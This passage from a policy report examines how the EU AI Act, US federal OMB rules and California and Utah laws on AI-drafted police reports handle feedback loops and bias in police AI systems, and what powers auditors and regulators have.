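The answer also affects whether the agency needs a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A provider must repeat this check after a "substantial modification". In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes an unclear case in which a company periodically retrains a recruitment model on the latest year of applications, slightly changing how it performs for different groups. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider set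 out those changes in advance, and the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. A provider could therefore describe its yearly fine-tuning in the first assessment and avoid repeating the assessment, even if the results gradually become more skewed. To prevent that, the plan should state how much the results for each group may shift before a new assessment is needed. As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

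An agency that adapts a commercial LLM may also take on more responsibility than it expects. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. By the same logic, a police force that turned a general chatbot into a tool for scoring suspects would have to meet the provider's duties itself. Under the 2026 amendments, the chatbot's original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

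#### The ban on predicting individual offending

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it also generally does not cover purely place-based forecasts.

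The word "solely" limits how far the ban can prevent feedback loops. A score that combined a person's profile with earlier arrests might still be allowed, even though an earlier version of the same system might have prompted some of those arrests. An arrest is a verifiable fact even when it happened only because officers followed a model's output to that person. The ban may stop the crudest systems, but it does not require anyone to check how the facts in a file were obtained.

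#### Police data and outside access

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect information on how their products perform in use, known as *post-market monitoring*. This could reveal a feedback loop, but Article 72(2), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, excludes the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement agencies. The corresponding recital, number 155, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the same exclusion, even though it describes monitoring as key to controlling the risks of systems that continue to learn. A company that sells a scoring tool to the police may therefore never learn what happened to the people the tool scored.

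The exclusion is narrower than it may sound, because AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original Act, defines data as sensitive in this sense only if disclosing them could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Disclosing the number of stops in each district last year would rarely do so, and neither would disclosing most closed files. A police force can also share more than the law requires and examine its own data for a feedback loop.

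National regulators will have much better access than vendors or journalists. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, they can see a high-risk system's documents and its training, validation and testing data, and in some cases its source code. If a system breaks the rules or poses a risk, they can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. If a police force is the provider, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only officials with the required security clearance may read them. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights will generally have to go through the regulator, though they keep any powers they have under other laws.

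Some of the Act's limits could still prevent a regulator from finding a loop. Providers and deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, but six months of logs would not cover two annual rounds of fine-tuning. Providers of Annex III systems, apart from some biometric ones, can carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an outsider might not look at the system until someone complained.

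Since July 2026, a wider permission to process sensitive data has let an agency use data on ethnicity or religion to look for bias when no other data would do. The new rule specifically mentions outputs that influence future inputs. But it does not require the agency to look for bias, and it forbids transferring the sensitive data to other parties or giving them access. An outside auditor would therefore probably have to write the analysis for the agency's own staff to run.

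### Federal rules in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classifies a system as *high-impact* if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Several law-enforcement uses are presumed to meet this test, including risk assessments of individuals and crime forecasts. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems or to state and local police.

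Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for each high-impact AI system or stop using it. They have to test a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, keep people in charge of decisions and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Five months after the deadline, Cohn reported that the IRS had not assessed the risks of some of its AI uses, though the requirements cover only high-impact uses and not every use is high-impact.

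These practices could uncover a loop, but none requires a test for one. An agency that monitored only accuracy on its own records could satisfy the monitoring rule and still miss a loop. Someone who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, but the reviewer can work at the same agency. An agency without access to a vendor's code, model or data may test the system from outside, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. This can expose a bias in one version of a model but cannot show which records were used to train the next one.

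### State laws on AI-drafted police reports

California has gone further than the federal rules on one part of the problem, the text of police reports. LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025) records that the bill became law in October 2025, and the section it added to the state's criminal code is reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*. Since January 2026, state and local police have had to meet these requirements whenever AI drafts all or part of a report:

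- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it in full or in part.
- The officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency must record who used the AI and which audio or video it drew on.

EFF supported the bill because the drafts would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which passages the AI wrote. EFF had accused the makers of such tools of deliberately obscuring this. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

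The drafts could also help an auditor look for a feedback loop in wording. If a phrase such as "became agitated" appeared in 10 per cent of first drafts in 2026 and 25 per cent in 2028, the auditor could compare drafts with signed reports to see how often officers had removed it. The auditor could then check whether the company had trained its newer model on those reports. However, agencies do not have to record which version of the program wrote a draft, so the auditor might have to work that out from dates.

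The restrictions on vendors may allow such training. A company may not sell or share the information an agency provides, or use it except for the agency's purposes or to comply with a court order. But it may have access to the data for "bias mitigation, accuracy improvement, or system refinement". A company could argue that fine-tuning its drafting tool on officers' corrections counts as refinement, and the drafts that California requires agencies to keep would provide the training material.

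The law covers tools that draft a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It would probably not cover an officer who typed a sentence into a general chatbot and uploaded some photographs, as the immigration agent in the Chicago case did, and it does not bind federal agents in any case. It also does not require a record of why an officer made a stop, so an auditor could trace the wording of a report without learning that a model had selected the driver.

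Utah's 2025 law is more limited. Reports that contain AI-generated text must carry a notice and a statement that the author checked them for accuracy, but agencies do not have to keep the first draft. Without that draft, nobody can tell how much of a report the officer changed.

### Audits without the power to stop a system

Some critics regard audits as close to useless unless the auditor can demand records and halt the system, because otherwise an agency can choose what to show, publish a favourable summary and carry on. A weak audit can also do harm, because officials may cite it as proof that a system is fair when the auditor saw only one version. In Los Angeles, even an inspector general with inside access could not establish whether PredPol worked.

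There is also some evidence that auditors can have an effect without the power to order a system switched off. Neither the inspector general in Los Angeles nor the court of audit in Rotterdam had that power, yet both cities stopped using the programmes their auditors had criticised. Public criticism gave elected officials a reason to act. Amsterdam ended its own trial after poor results, without an order from a regulator. However, these are only three cities, and journalists are more likely to write about places where an audit had some effect than about places where officials ignored one.

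For feedback loops, the critics have the stronger case on access. Public pressure can end a programme once someone has shown that it is unfair, but showing that a disparity is growing requires records from several versions of the model. The power to stop a system matters somewhat less, because an auditor could instead have the power to block the next retraining while the agency investigates and keeps its current model. This would prevent further compounding through training, but any existing bias would remain, and the records would still have gaps for places where the model sends nobody.

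An agency can use its purchase contract, without waiting for a new law, to require the vendor to keep every version of the system and its training data, give a named auditor access to them, and hold back any update the auditor objects to. These terms are much easier to obtain before the sale, while the vendor still wants the agency's business.
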